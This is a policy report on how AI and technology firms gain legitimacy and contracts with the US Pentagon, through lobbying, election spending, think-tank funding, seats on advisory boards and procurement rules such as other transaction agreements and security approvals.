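Military work doesn't predict which firms join other alliances either. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft and Palantir among the founders of a 2026 cybersecurity alliance and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out. All five companies had worked for the Pentagon. The alliance builds open-source tools for security teams, so the three firms probably stayed out more because they sell closed models.

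### From a letter to a rule

Other transaction (OT) agreements, contracts exempt from most procurement regulations, are an example of what trade associations can achieve. The four frontier firms received their summer 2025 awards through OTs, after technology companies and their investors had been asking for wider use of them for years.

The first well-known advocates of other transaction agreements (OTs) were individuals. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, praised the agreements before a House committee in 2018 and recommended them the next year as chair of a Pentagon advisory board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Trade associations were involved by 2022. In *Key NDAA Passages Support Emerging Tech*, the Alliance for Commercial Technology in Government counted several changes in the 2023 defence act among its "key wins", including an extension of OTs to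 the intelligence agencies. It also listed a new requirement for a written national security justification and a notice to Congress for production agreements above $100 million, which suggests that it wanted more than looser rules.

In June 2023 a group of venture capital firms and defence start-ups sent the Pentagon an open letter on procurement. *Venture Capital Firms and Non-Traditional Defense Technology Contractors Push for DoD Procurement*, published by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, describes promising signs, citing a House committee's approval of a $1 billion fund for unconventional suppliers. But the committee voted the day before the letter went out, so the letter can't have caused the vote.

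Six weeks later the Software in Defense Coalition and its two usual partners wrote to the leaders of two House committees. According to Federal News Network, they argued that the government was not making full use of OTs. They asked Congress to order a report on how often agencies used the agreements and how well they worked, and to train officials in using them. Warren Katz, who chaired the Alliance for Commercial Technology in Government, described the letter as mostly "thanking Congress for being smart", with one or two small additions.

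The National Venture Capital Association (2024) and its partners wrote again in July 2024 to endorse a House clause clarifying how a successful prototype could lead to further contracts. The final act, signed that December, contained a version of the clause. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the Pentagon could now split follow-on production into several awards without competition. The act also let less senior officials approve large prototype agreements.

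The executive branch made the decisive change. On 6 March 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), which made OTs and a simplified form of competition the default for software under the Pentagon's preferred purchasing process. He also barred the Pentagon's branches from adding restrictions unless a statute required them. A month later President Trump extended this approach to defence purchases generally through the White House's *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base* (2025), which gives OTs a "general preference". Congress then widened OT authority in the 2026 defence act to cover more experimentation and prototyping, according to GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

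The associations' 2023 letter proposed a report and some training, and the rule they eventually got went further. Their lobbying was probably not the only reason, because the Pentagon was already moving in that direction. It made about 1,700 OT awards in 2019 and about 7,400 in 2024, and its own innovation unit had championed the agreements since about 2016. Hegseth was also generally hostile to procurement bureaucracy when he arrived. The letters' clearest effect was on the 2024 clause, but Congress had drafted it before the associations endorsed it in writing. The associations may have helped with the drafting in meetings that left no public record.

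The rule also came before good evidence was available. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many OTs it had or what they were worth, and congressional auditors found that the data was still poor in September 2025. The report the associations had requested would have been useful to their critics too.

The associations wrote in the name of small companies, but the biggest winners may have been OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all received OT agreements within months of Hegseth's memo. These four firms could benefit from the campaign without visibly running it.

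### What the companies spend on lobbying

The best figure for defence lobbying alone comes from the Bulletin, which studied nine AI companies chosen because they had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizeable stake in a winner. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The companies and their employees also gave the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy about 60% more in 2024 than in 2022.

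The nine companies are a wider group than the frontier firms. Some of them hardly lobbied a decade ago, so a large percentage rise was almost inevitable. The increase in contributions also spans a midterm and a presidential election, and donors usually give more in presidential years. Some of the money came from individual employees, who may have had no part in company strategy. The Bulletin calls the amounts modest compared with those of the five largest traditional contractors.

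The companies' quarterly disclosures are more recent but cover lobbying on every subject. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (both 2026).

| Firm | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Topics Axios reported |
|---|---|---|---|
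| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | Defence procurement, supply-chain risk, acceptable use policy, export controls, safety standards |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Privacy, children's online safety, energy |

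Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Its disclosures for early 2026 included the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. It still listed defence procurement in the second quarter, but by then it was also in a dispute with the Commerce Department, which had imposed export controls on it in June. The disclosures do not divide spending by topic, so it is unclear how much of the increase was for defence.

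Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 22% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, which is hard to reconcile with other reports. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) found that the two AI firms spent $3.17 million between them that quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, so the three together should have spent little more than $5 million. Project On Government Oversight may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Its total is useful for the trend but shouldn't be added to the table.

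AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The nine companies' $7.7 million for defence equals about 6% of that, though the two figures count different companies. Most AI lobbying concerns issues such as copyright, privacy and chips.

### Election money

Election spending has even less to do with defence. The money goes mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to political groups that do not disclose their donors.

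That total combines two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework for AI. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the group's main aim as overriding stricter state laws on matters such as consumer protection and liability, and does not mention military purchasing. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

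The networks received more in donations than they spent on candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some of the rest was still in the bank after the vote, including just over $20 million at Leading the Future.

The two networks spent more than $20 million on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does little to show that voters wanted light regulation. After that the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The most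 that Leading the Future's committees spent on any of the competitive races was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

The networks could affect military work because legislators who owe their seats to AI money would presumably be friendlier to AI firms on military purchasing, if they sit on the armed services committees, as well as on regulation. But candidates who attracted AI money often lost, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

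### How the industry divided over Anthropic

The split between the two networks began months before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the dispute divided AI companies in a similar way. OpenAI took the classified work that Anthropic had refused to do on the Pentagon's terms, though it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same deal. Google, xAI and others followed.

Employees were more united than the companies they work for. In their open letter, staff at Google and OpenAI had asked the companies to jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Bulletin reports that OpenAI staff are also supporting Guardrails Alliance, a new political committee that wants stronger AI regulation. This puts them in opposition to the network that OpenAI's president finances.

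The companies could not easily have done what the letter asked. Competitors are allowed to agree on how to test a model, but US antitrust law may treat an agreement to refuse the same customer's terms as an illegal boycott. Each company could have refused on its own, but had a strong incentive to leave that to the others.

The trade associations supported Anthropic by defending a supplier's freedom to negotiate terms, a narrower cause than the company's limits on use. After the September ruling, CCIA complained about uncertainty for contractors, a complaint Google could share without taking a view on autonomous weapons. CCIA criticised the Pentagon's position in public while its members kept their contracts, which is how an association spreads political risk.

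### Pressure or persuasion

The Campaign Legal Center sees all this as ordinary interest-group politics. It says the AI industry has copied the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily to punish its critics, and that oil and drug companies used similar methods long before. Traditional defence contractors behave similarly. NDIA, one of their associations, publishes a list of the clauses in the 2025 defence act that it "successfully advocated for or against".

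Institutional theory suggests another reading, that the groups are also teaching people to see AI firms as normal military suppliers. Asking whether a campaign could succeed without changing anyone's opinion helps tell the two readings apart. A campaign for a purchasing clause could, because the firms could use the clause anyway, but a ranking of defence start-ups would be pointless unless investors and officials took it seriously.

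By that test, the election money is almost entirely pressure. It went to candidates who might vote as the donors wanted on regulation, and the advertising doesn't seem to have improved anyone's view of AI. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Ashforth and Gibbs warned that heavy-handed efforts can cost an organisation legitimacy, and Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats suggests that its strategists saw a similar danger.

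The Silicon Valley Defense Group's work fits the legitimacy reading better. Besides its rankings, it sponsored the first Stanford conference on technology and national security, near the campuses where engineers had protested against Maven. The same reading fits a less noticed clause that the three associations endorsed in 2024, which would have required the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, to work with industry on its curriculum. Aldrich and Fiol recommended that new industries get into the curriculum, because people who learn about an industry in training do not find it strange.

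The campaign for OTs falls in between. The associations wanted easier contracts for their members, and that interest is enough to explain the campaign. But since Hegseth's memo, officials who buy software under the preferred process have to explain why they did not use an OT. This gave the firms regulative legitimacy, and over time perhaps cognitive legitimacy, whether or not any lobbyist was thinking about acceptance.

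## Think tanks, advisory bodies and exchanges of staff

A trade association can make its members' requests look less selfish, but everyone knows that they fund it. An endorsement from an outside expert is more persuasive. When a company announces that the armed forces need its product, listeners discount the claim because the company would make it whether or not it was true. An analyst with nothing to gain would presumably make the same claim only after studying the matter, so it is better evidence. Buyers and legislators who cannot judge an AI model for themselves depend especially heavily on such opinions. Many of them come from think tanks, which are research institutes that try to influence policy.

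Disclosing who funds an expert should weaken this effect, since readers can then discount the expert too. But readers have to see the information, and few look up an institute's donors after reading an article. UnHerd's *Who's funding DC's pro-war think tanks* (2025) cites Thomas Mahnken, who argued in Foreign Affairs that the government should give defence companies steadier demand. The magazine printed his title but did not mention that his institute, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, takes money from most of the five largest contractors and from the countries he thought needed American weapons. Experts rarely mention such conflicts when they testify to Congress either, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy.

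### Which firms give, and to whom

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute that specialises in defence, publishes its donors' contributions in ranges. In the year to September 2025, it received at least $500,000 from Amazon and between $100,000 and $249,999 each from Google, Meta and the weapons maker Anduril. Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, which prepares training data, each gave between $50,000 and $99,999.

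Three other large institutes publish similar lists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) names its business donors in *Corporations*, and its *Our Donors* dates the lists to the same twelve months. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers calendar year 2025, and Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) covers the year to June 2025.

| Institute | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
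|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | $500,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 |
| CSIS | $250,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Atlantic Council | $500,000–999,999 | $250,000–499,999 | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Brookings | $500,000–999,999 | Not listed | $250,000–499,999 | $100,000–249,999 |

Amazon and its cloud division gave separately to CNAS and the Atlantic Council, and the table lists only the larger gift. Google's charitable arm gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025, after the period the table covers (Brookings 2026).

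These are small sums for the companies. Meta's gifts in the table add up to between $500,000 and $1.1 million, less than it spends on lobbying in a month. The gifts are also not obviously connected with selling to the military. Google and Facebook were already giving CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in fiscal year 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, when Google's two-year-old pledge not to build weapons was still in force. Both companies had many other reasons to care what Washington thought, including China policy and regulation.

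OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear on any of the four institutes' donor lists. Brookings does not let companies give anonymously, and CNAS says it acknowledges every donor, so the firms probably gave nothing to either. The Atlantic Council accepts anonymous gifts, so its list is weaker evidence. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest backers of Anthropic and OpenAI, gave to all four institutes, but as Pentagon suppliers they have their own reasons to give.

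In 2026, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had secretly funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a Californian child-safety campaign. According to Futurism, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and organisers at several child-safety nonprofits did not know this. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader who was left with "a very grimy feeling". The story is not evidence that OpenAI secretly pays defence institutes, but it illustrates the risk of hiding a donor, because people who find out later may turn against the company as well as the campaign.

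Traditional contractors have funded these institutes for much longer. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) counted $7 million from Pentagon contractors to the top 75 foreign policy think tanks in 2024, including $2.53 million to the Atlantic Council and $1.42 million to CNAS. About 40% of the institutes disclose no donors, so the real total is higher. Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025) counted $34.7 million to 50 institutes from 2019 to 2023, which is also about $7 million a year, so there is no sign of a surge.

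Amazon and its cloud division gave at least $1.95 million to the four institutes in the table. Northrop Grumman, the largest donor among contractors in Quincy's 2024 count, gave $1.1 million to all the institutes on the tracker. Either Amazon's giving has grown quickly or Quincy does not treat Amazon as a Pentagon contractor, in which case the $7 million figure leaves out much of what technology companies give.

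### Philanthropists with stakes in AI

The largest AI-related gifts to CNAS came from a foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). InfluenceWatch lists a 2025 grant of $8.3 million from it for a programme on AI security and stability. The grant equals 59% of CNAS's 2024 revenue, though it may cover several years. Coefficient Giving also gave the Atlantic Council more than $1 million in 2025. Its main funders are the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

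Moskovitz could benefit financially if Washington comes to see Anthropic as a responsible supplier, but the foundation's grants do not fit well with profit as the only motive. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Work on AI Governance* records an earlier grant of $4.8 million over three years, made because of the foundation's concern about risks from advanced AI. Another grant, of $101,187, paid for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing accidental conflict. A funder who only wanted to sell models to the Pentagon would probably not have paid for that. Still, a foundation can be sincere about safety and also benefit financially when officials adopt its view of which companies are safe.

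Anthropic is tied to CNAS through the institute's chief executive, Richard Fontaine. In June 2025 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that helps it achieve its public benefit mission. Fontaine had advised the Pentagon for four years as a member of its Defense Policy Board. He also sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council, with former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Such people can tell the company how officials think, and officials can take their joining as a sign that people they respect have looked at the company and approved. Fontaine's roles at Anthropic are public, but readers of CNAS's work on AI have to consider them as well as the institute's donor list.

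Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, cofounded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington nonprofit whose AI+ Expo in June 2025 brought companies and officials together. Goldman heard senior military leaders there describe Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian air bases as an example of how AI is changing war, while procurement experts discussed how the Pentagon could buy faster. OpenAI may be missing from the think tanks' donor lists, but it appeared alongside the experts at the expo. It presented its o3 model, which was by then running on a secure government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the same week OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sponsored a gala held by another group, the Washington AI Network, where the commerce secretary spoke.

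An expo probably builds more cognitive legitimacy than a report. An officer who has watched a general and an OpenAI engineer speak from neighbouring stands is unlikely to find the combination strange the next time. It is less clear whether expos change any decisions, since the people who attend are already interested in military AI.

### Whether money changes what experts conclude

Quincy's researchers believe think tanks are less likely to criticise a contractor when doing so would put that contractor's funding at risk. This can happen without anyone pressuring an author, because a researcher who needs to renew a grant can choose another subject.

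Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, counted media citations of think tanks in articles about US military involvement in Ukraine. Think tanks with money from the defence industry received 85% of the citations, seven times as many as think tanks that refuse such money. Outlets rarely mentioned the conflict of interest, even when the expert recommended something that would benefit the industry.

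This measures who gets quoted, and is weak evidence of whether money changed anyone's opinion. Large institutes that employ many former officials attract both journalists and donors, so they would probably dominate the coverage anyway. A fairer test would compare the recommendations of funded and unfunded institutes of similar size.

Quincy also suggested that contractor money might explain why so many institutes supported the 2026 war with Iran. It cited the Atlantic Council, the biggest recipient, as a long-standing supporter of such a war. But three of the institutes it criticised most sharply, including the American Enterprise Institute, disclose no donors, so outsiders cannot compare their funding with their positions. Quincy has its own position on the war, which is a reason to be careful with its explanation, though it doesn't make its sums wrong.

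The usual reply is that donors choose institutes that already agree with them. If the Atlantic Council had long wanted a confrontation with Iran, arms makers had no need to persuade it. The donor lists fit this explanation and Quincy's equally well, because hawkish institutes would have contractors among their donors in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare an institute's positions before and after a donor arrives or leaves, or compare programmes within an institute that have different funders.

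Even if donors only fund people who already agree with them, the money lets those people hire assistants, hold conferences and publish more often, while analysts who think the Pentagon should buy less AI have to find other funders. Legislators then hear one view more often and may mistake it for a consensus among experts. This seems the most likely way for funding to matter, and Freeman's 85% is consistent with it.

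There is even less evidence on frontier AI. These counts cover Ukraine, Iran and contractors in general, and none compares what institutes with and without money from Google or Meta write about military AI. CNAS would also be a difficult test case, because its biggest donors that year included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had just signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If CNAS's analysts favoured buying commercial models, the Pentagon's funding could explain it as well as the companies' funding could. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions.

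### Seats on official boards

A company can't buy a seat on a government advisory body, so membership looks like recognition by the state. Schmidt chaired two such bodies. At the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts that the Pentagon set up in 2016, he helped write the department's ethical principles for AI in 2019. At the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, he pressed for more defence spending and faster adoption of military AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that critics objected because he was investing in AI start-ups at the same time through the venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors.

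Like Schmidt before him, Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and cofounder of the AI company Inflection, was appointed to the Defense Innovation Board, according to GovConWire's *DOD Announces 7 New Members of Defense Innovation Board*. The board's job was to give independent advice.

Hegseth has since replaced the members of both main boards. In 2026 he merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, listed the new board's 33 members with their doctorates and military ranks but not their employers, so readers would have to research each member's financial interests themselves. The board's first assignments included a missile test site in the Pacific and the Pentagon's methods for delivering software.

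The Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy and the shape of the armed forces, attracted more attention. Hegseth dismissed its members in April 2025 because he wanted "fresh thinking", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. In June 2026 he named 15 new members, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Theo Wold of Palantir, and Blake Masters, a technology start-up investor who used to work for Palantir's cofounder Peter Thiel. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anduril, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth Is Quietly Continuing to Refashion*. Andreessen is also a major donor to Leading the Future.

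*Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports that at least eight of the board's 15 members have close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. It compares this with a 2003 analysis, which found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies with large defence contracts. The share seems to have risen from 30% to at least 53%, but the figures are not quite comparable because the new count includes ties to foreign governments. The article also lists members from outside the industry, such as an editor who had opposed American involvement in the 2025 war with Iran.

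Andreessen's appointment is legal, as The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* acknowledges. Supporters of such appointments can argue that the people who know most about a new technology nearly always have money in it, and that the boards only advise. This argument has some merit, because the Pentagon had lost touch with Silicon Valley and needed people who understood it. But it is stronger for engineers than for investors, and the Pentagon could also ask academics or former employees who have sold their shares. Advice about what kind of force to build can be worth more to an investor than any single contract, because it affects what the Pentagon will want to buy for years.

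### Executives in uniform

In June 2025, the month OpenAI won its first large Pentagon agreement, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who had published an essay on defence reform eight months earlier. The Army's chief of staff swore them in to a new unit, the Executive Innovation Corps, to help modernise the Army's technology.

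Executives who take the military oath can reach engineers and soldiers in a way that a contract does not. Engineers who protested against Project Maven in 2018 objected to their employer working for the military, and by 2025 senior people from the industry were joining it. Soldiers may see an executive in uniform as more of a colleague than a salesman. The Army also gains knowledge from the four executives that it would struggle to hire, since it can hardly match technology salaries. The objection is that reserve officers who help to modernise the Army learn what it will want, while their companies hope to supply it. Rules can keep an officer away from a particular contract, but the officer will still know what they have heard.

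Other people have moved into government full time. The Bulletin names Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who came from Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, who came from Anduril. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. None of the three came from a frontier AI firm. Most of the companies with alumni in senior posts have always been open to military work.

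Some connections are through family. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at 1789 Capital and led its investment in Reflection AI, one of the companies with a classified-network agreement. A family tie is hard to describe as expertise, and a company may gain access without convincing anyone that it deserves it.

Fortune (2026) reported that several technology chiefs had put executives seen as Trump allies in charge of government affairs. Anthropic had instead recruited a former senator and a former CIA official, whose experience would have impressed most earlier administrations.

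### The Pentagon's break with the institutes

The Pentagon under Hegseth distrusts the institutes whose approval used to matter. In March 2025 he ordered the Pentagon to close its Office of Net Assessment, an internal research office, and cancel the office's contracts. Breaking Defense expected several Washington think tanks to suffer (*Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). CNAS received at least $250,000 from the office in fiscal year 2020.

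In July the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, and days later it suspended participation in all think-tank events. The official reason was to avoid "lending its name and credibility" to organisations opposed to the administration's values (Phillips, 2025, *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks in new move*). Officials evidently believed that an institute gains standing when a general speaks at its conference, just as a company gains standing from the institute.

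Hegseth went further in the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), a memo signed on 27 February, the day his deadline for Anthropic expired. He cancelled 93 fellowships that let senior officers spend a year at an outside institution, starting with the 2026–2027 academic year. Most of the places were at universities. Seven Washington institutes lost 15 between them, including all four in the table above. Hegseth listed possible replacements such as Liberty University and Hillsdale College, and his criteria included both "intellectual freedom" and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* said the cancelled programmes no longer met the Pentagon's standards for rigour, realism and relevance.

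The Pentagon's break with think tanks is not complete. A 2026 U.S. Navy notice cites Hegseth's memo but still invites officers to apply for places at leading think tanks and in industry for 2027–2028. Takshashila Institution's *The Pentagon's Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* had already argued in 2025 that the administration was redistributing influence more than ending it. The membership of the new Defense Policy Board supports this. Its chair and one other member come from the America First Policy Institute, whose senior fellow Thayer backed the government in Anthropic's D.C. case. Four more are fellows or alumni of the conservative Claremont Institute.

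This has made ties to the older institutes less valuable to AI firms. Anthropic had the closest personal tie to CNAS and lost its Pentagon business. Google, a regular donor, signed a classified-network agreement, but so did OpenAI and SpaceX, which do not appear on the donor lists. Four firms are too few to prove much, and Anthropic's contract dispute is enough to explain its exclusion. But if gifts to these institutes had been buying contracts, donors ought to have fared better than firms not on the lists. The gifts may be buying goodwill in Congress and the press, or among the former officials at these institutes who could return to government under another president.

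## Standards, security approvals and procurement rules

A company needs official approval to become a military supplier, though it can become one without giving money to a think tank, as OpenAI and SpaceX did. Before soldiers use a model on a military network, officials must authorise the computer system it runs on and sign a contract. For some weapons, senior officials must also review the design. These approvals give a firm regulative legitimacy. People often mistake one kind of approval for another, so a company with a security certificate can seem to have also passed a test of safety or ethics.

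### What each approval covers

A security authorisation concerns the protection of data. Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a GSA programme. A cloud company has to show how it controls logins, encrypts data and responds to break-ins, and an accredited assessor checks its answers against a list of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon adds its own requirements and sorts cloud services into Impact Levels: Level 2 for public information, Levels 4 and 5 for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 for data classified up to Secret. Top Secret networks have a separate process. The assessors look at the system around a model, so a model running in a Level 6 system can still give wrong answers.

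Management standards concern how a company runs its AI work. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, a company must make specific people responsible for AI, assess risks regularly and correct failures. Private certifiers audit companies against it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, also published in 2023, covers similar topics, but it is voluntary guidance and nobody certifies compliance. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for models.

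The third kind of approval concerns military use. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) notes that these are not legally binding, though the Pentagon may write them into directives or contracts. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is an internal Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must review such a weapon before development, to check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and again before fielding, to check that it can be used lawfully. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as allowing weapons that fire without a person approving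 each shot.

| Approval | Who writes it | What it checks | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | GSA, using NIST's controls | Security of a cloud service | Quality of the model's answers |
| Impact Levels | The Pentagon | Security for a given sensitivity of data | Quality of the model's answers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | A company's procedures | Any particular model |
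| NIST AI framework | NIST, after public consultation | Nothing, since it is guidance | Whether a company follows it |
| 2020 principles | The Pentagon | Nothing, unless a contract includes them | Whether a supplier follows them |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Design and lawfulness of autonomous weapons | Software that suggests targets to a person |

The last gap matters most for frontier AI firms. A language model that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, so it does not need the senior review. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden covered most other national security uses of AI. It required testing and impact assessments for uses such as classifying somebody as a terrorist, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. In March 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub, the Trump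 administration was still considering how to update the memorandum.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Commercial customers could use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud before it was offered to the military. Amazon also ran clouds for the US government that were approved for sensitive and classified data, and Palantir had its own approved software for military customers. In November 2024 the three companies announced that Claude would be available inside Palantir's platform, in an environment with Impact Level 6 approval. Officials could then treat Claude as a new part of a system they had already authorised, which is usually much less work than authorising a new system from an unfamiliar supplier.

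Anthropic still needed its own facility clearance, which concerns a company's owners, staff and premises. Each new version of Claude also had to pass the Pentagon's tests before it could be installed. Toh and Ayoub report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and that it used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the February strikes on Iran.

These steps established that the data was secure, the company was reliable and the software worked in its new setting. Only the Pentagon's own tests could have shown whether Claude was good at identifying targets, and the results are not public.

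ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI had announced it, a longer wait than Claude's. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the approval to months of security testing. The comparison with Claude is rough because the networks and dates differ, but it helps to explain why a young company would rather enter through another company's platform.

Entering the market through a host company also has a drawback. Toh and Ayoub note that Palantir supplies key components to several defence start-ups, so it benefits even when a competitor wins the contract. They worry that the shift to AI could replace one concentrated defence industry with another.

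Anthropic's approvals did not protect it in the dispute over its limits on the use of Claude. When the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Claude was already running on classified networks and the company held its clearance. A security authorisation shows that officials accepted a system on a particular date, but it is weak evidence that they will still want the supplier a year later.

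### Other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings

A firm whose model has been approved still needs a contract. The four frontier firms received theirs in 2025 as "other transaction" (OT) agreements. NASA used this type of agreement in the 1950s to move quickly during the space race, and Congress let the Pentagon's research agency use it on a trial basis in 1989. To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions. The easiest is usually to include a "nontraditional" contractor, meaning one that does not normally do business with the military.

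The Pentagon often pairs OTs with commercial solutions openings, which work roughly as follows:

1. Officials publish a problem they want to solve, without specifying the product.
2. Companies reply with short papers, slides or video demonstrations.
3. Officials judge each proposal on its merits and can choose several.
4. The chosen companies negotiate prototype agreements, including who will own the intellectual property.
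5. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from the same company without another competition, because the opening already counted as one.

The last step came from a short provision in the 2016 defence act. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, procurement specialist Lauren Dailey noticed it while reading the act, and the Pentagon's new innovation unit in Silicon Valley built its purchasing around it. This solved the problem of the long gap between a successful prototype and a paying contract, which had driven start-ups away.

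The yearly number of OT awards more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. Their annual value rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to about $18 billion in 2024. The associations that lobbied for wider use had a reasonable case. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* found that AI companies prefer contracts they can negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work goes on. Buying slowly can also leave soldiers with old equipment. Hegseth said the aim was "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

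In *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined $62.9 billion that the Pentagon spent through these agreements (OTs) over four years, 90% of it on prototypes. The Pentagon tracks production under OTs but not under the standard contracts that follow from OT prototypes, so it doesn't know how many prototypes led to anything soldiers use. It agreed to start tracking those contracts.

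It is also hard to tell who receives the money, because about $24.5 billion, or 39%, went to four organisations that manage consortia and pass most of it on to their members. Toh and Ayoub say that most OT money has gone to traditional contractors. Four such companies on GAO's list of the ten largest recipients received about 13% directly, so if the claim is right, the rest of the traditional contractors' share must have come through consortia or smaller awards. The Pentagon has no combined figures on nontraditional companies that could settle the question. The nontraditional category is also broad, and on GAO's list it includes Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion.

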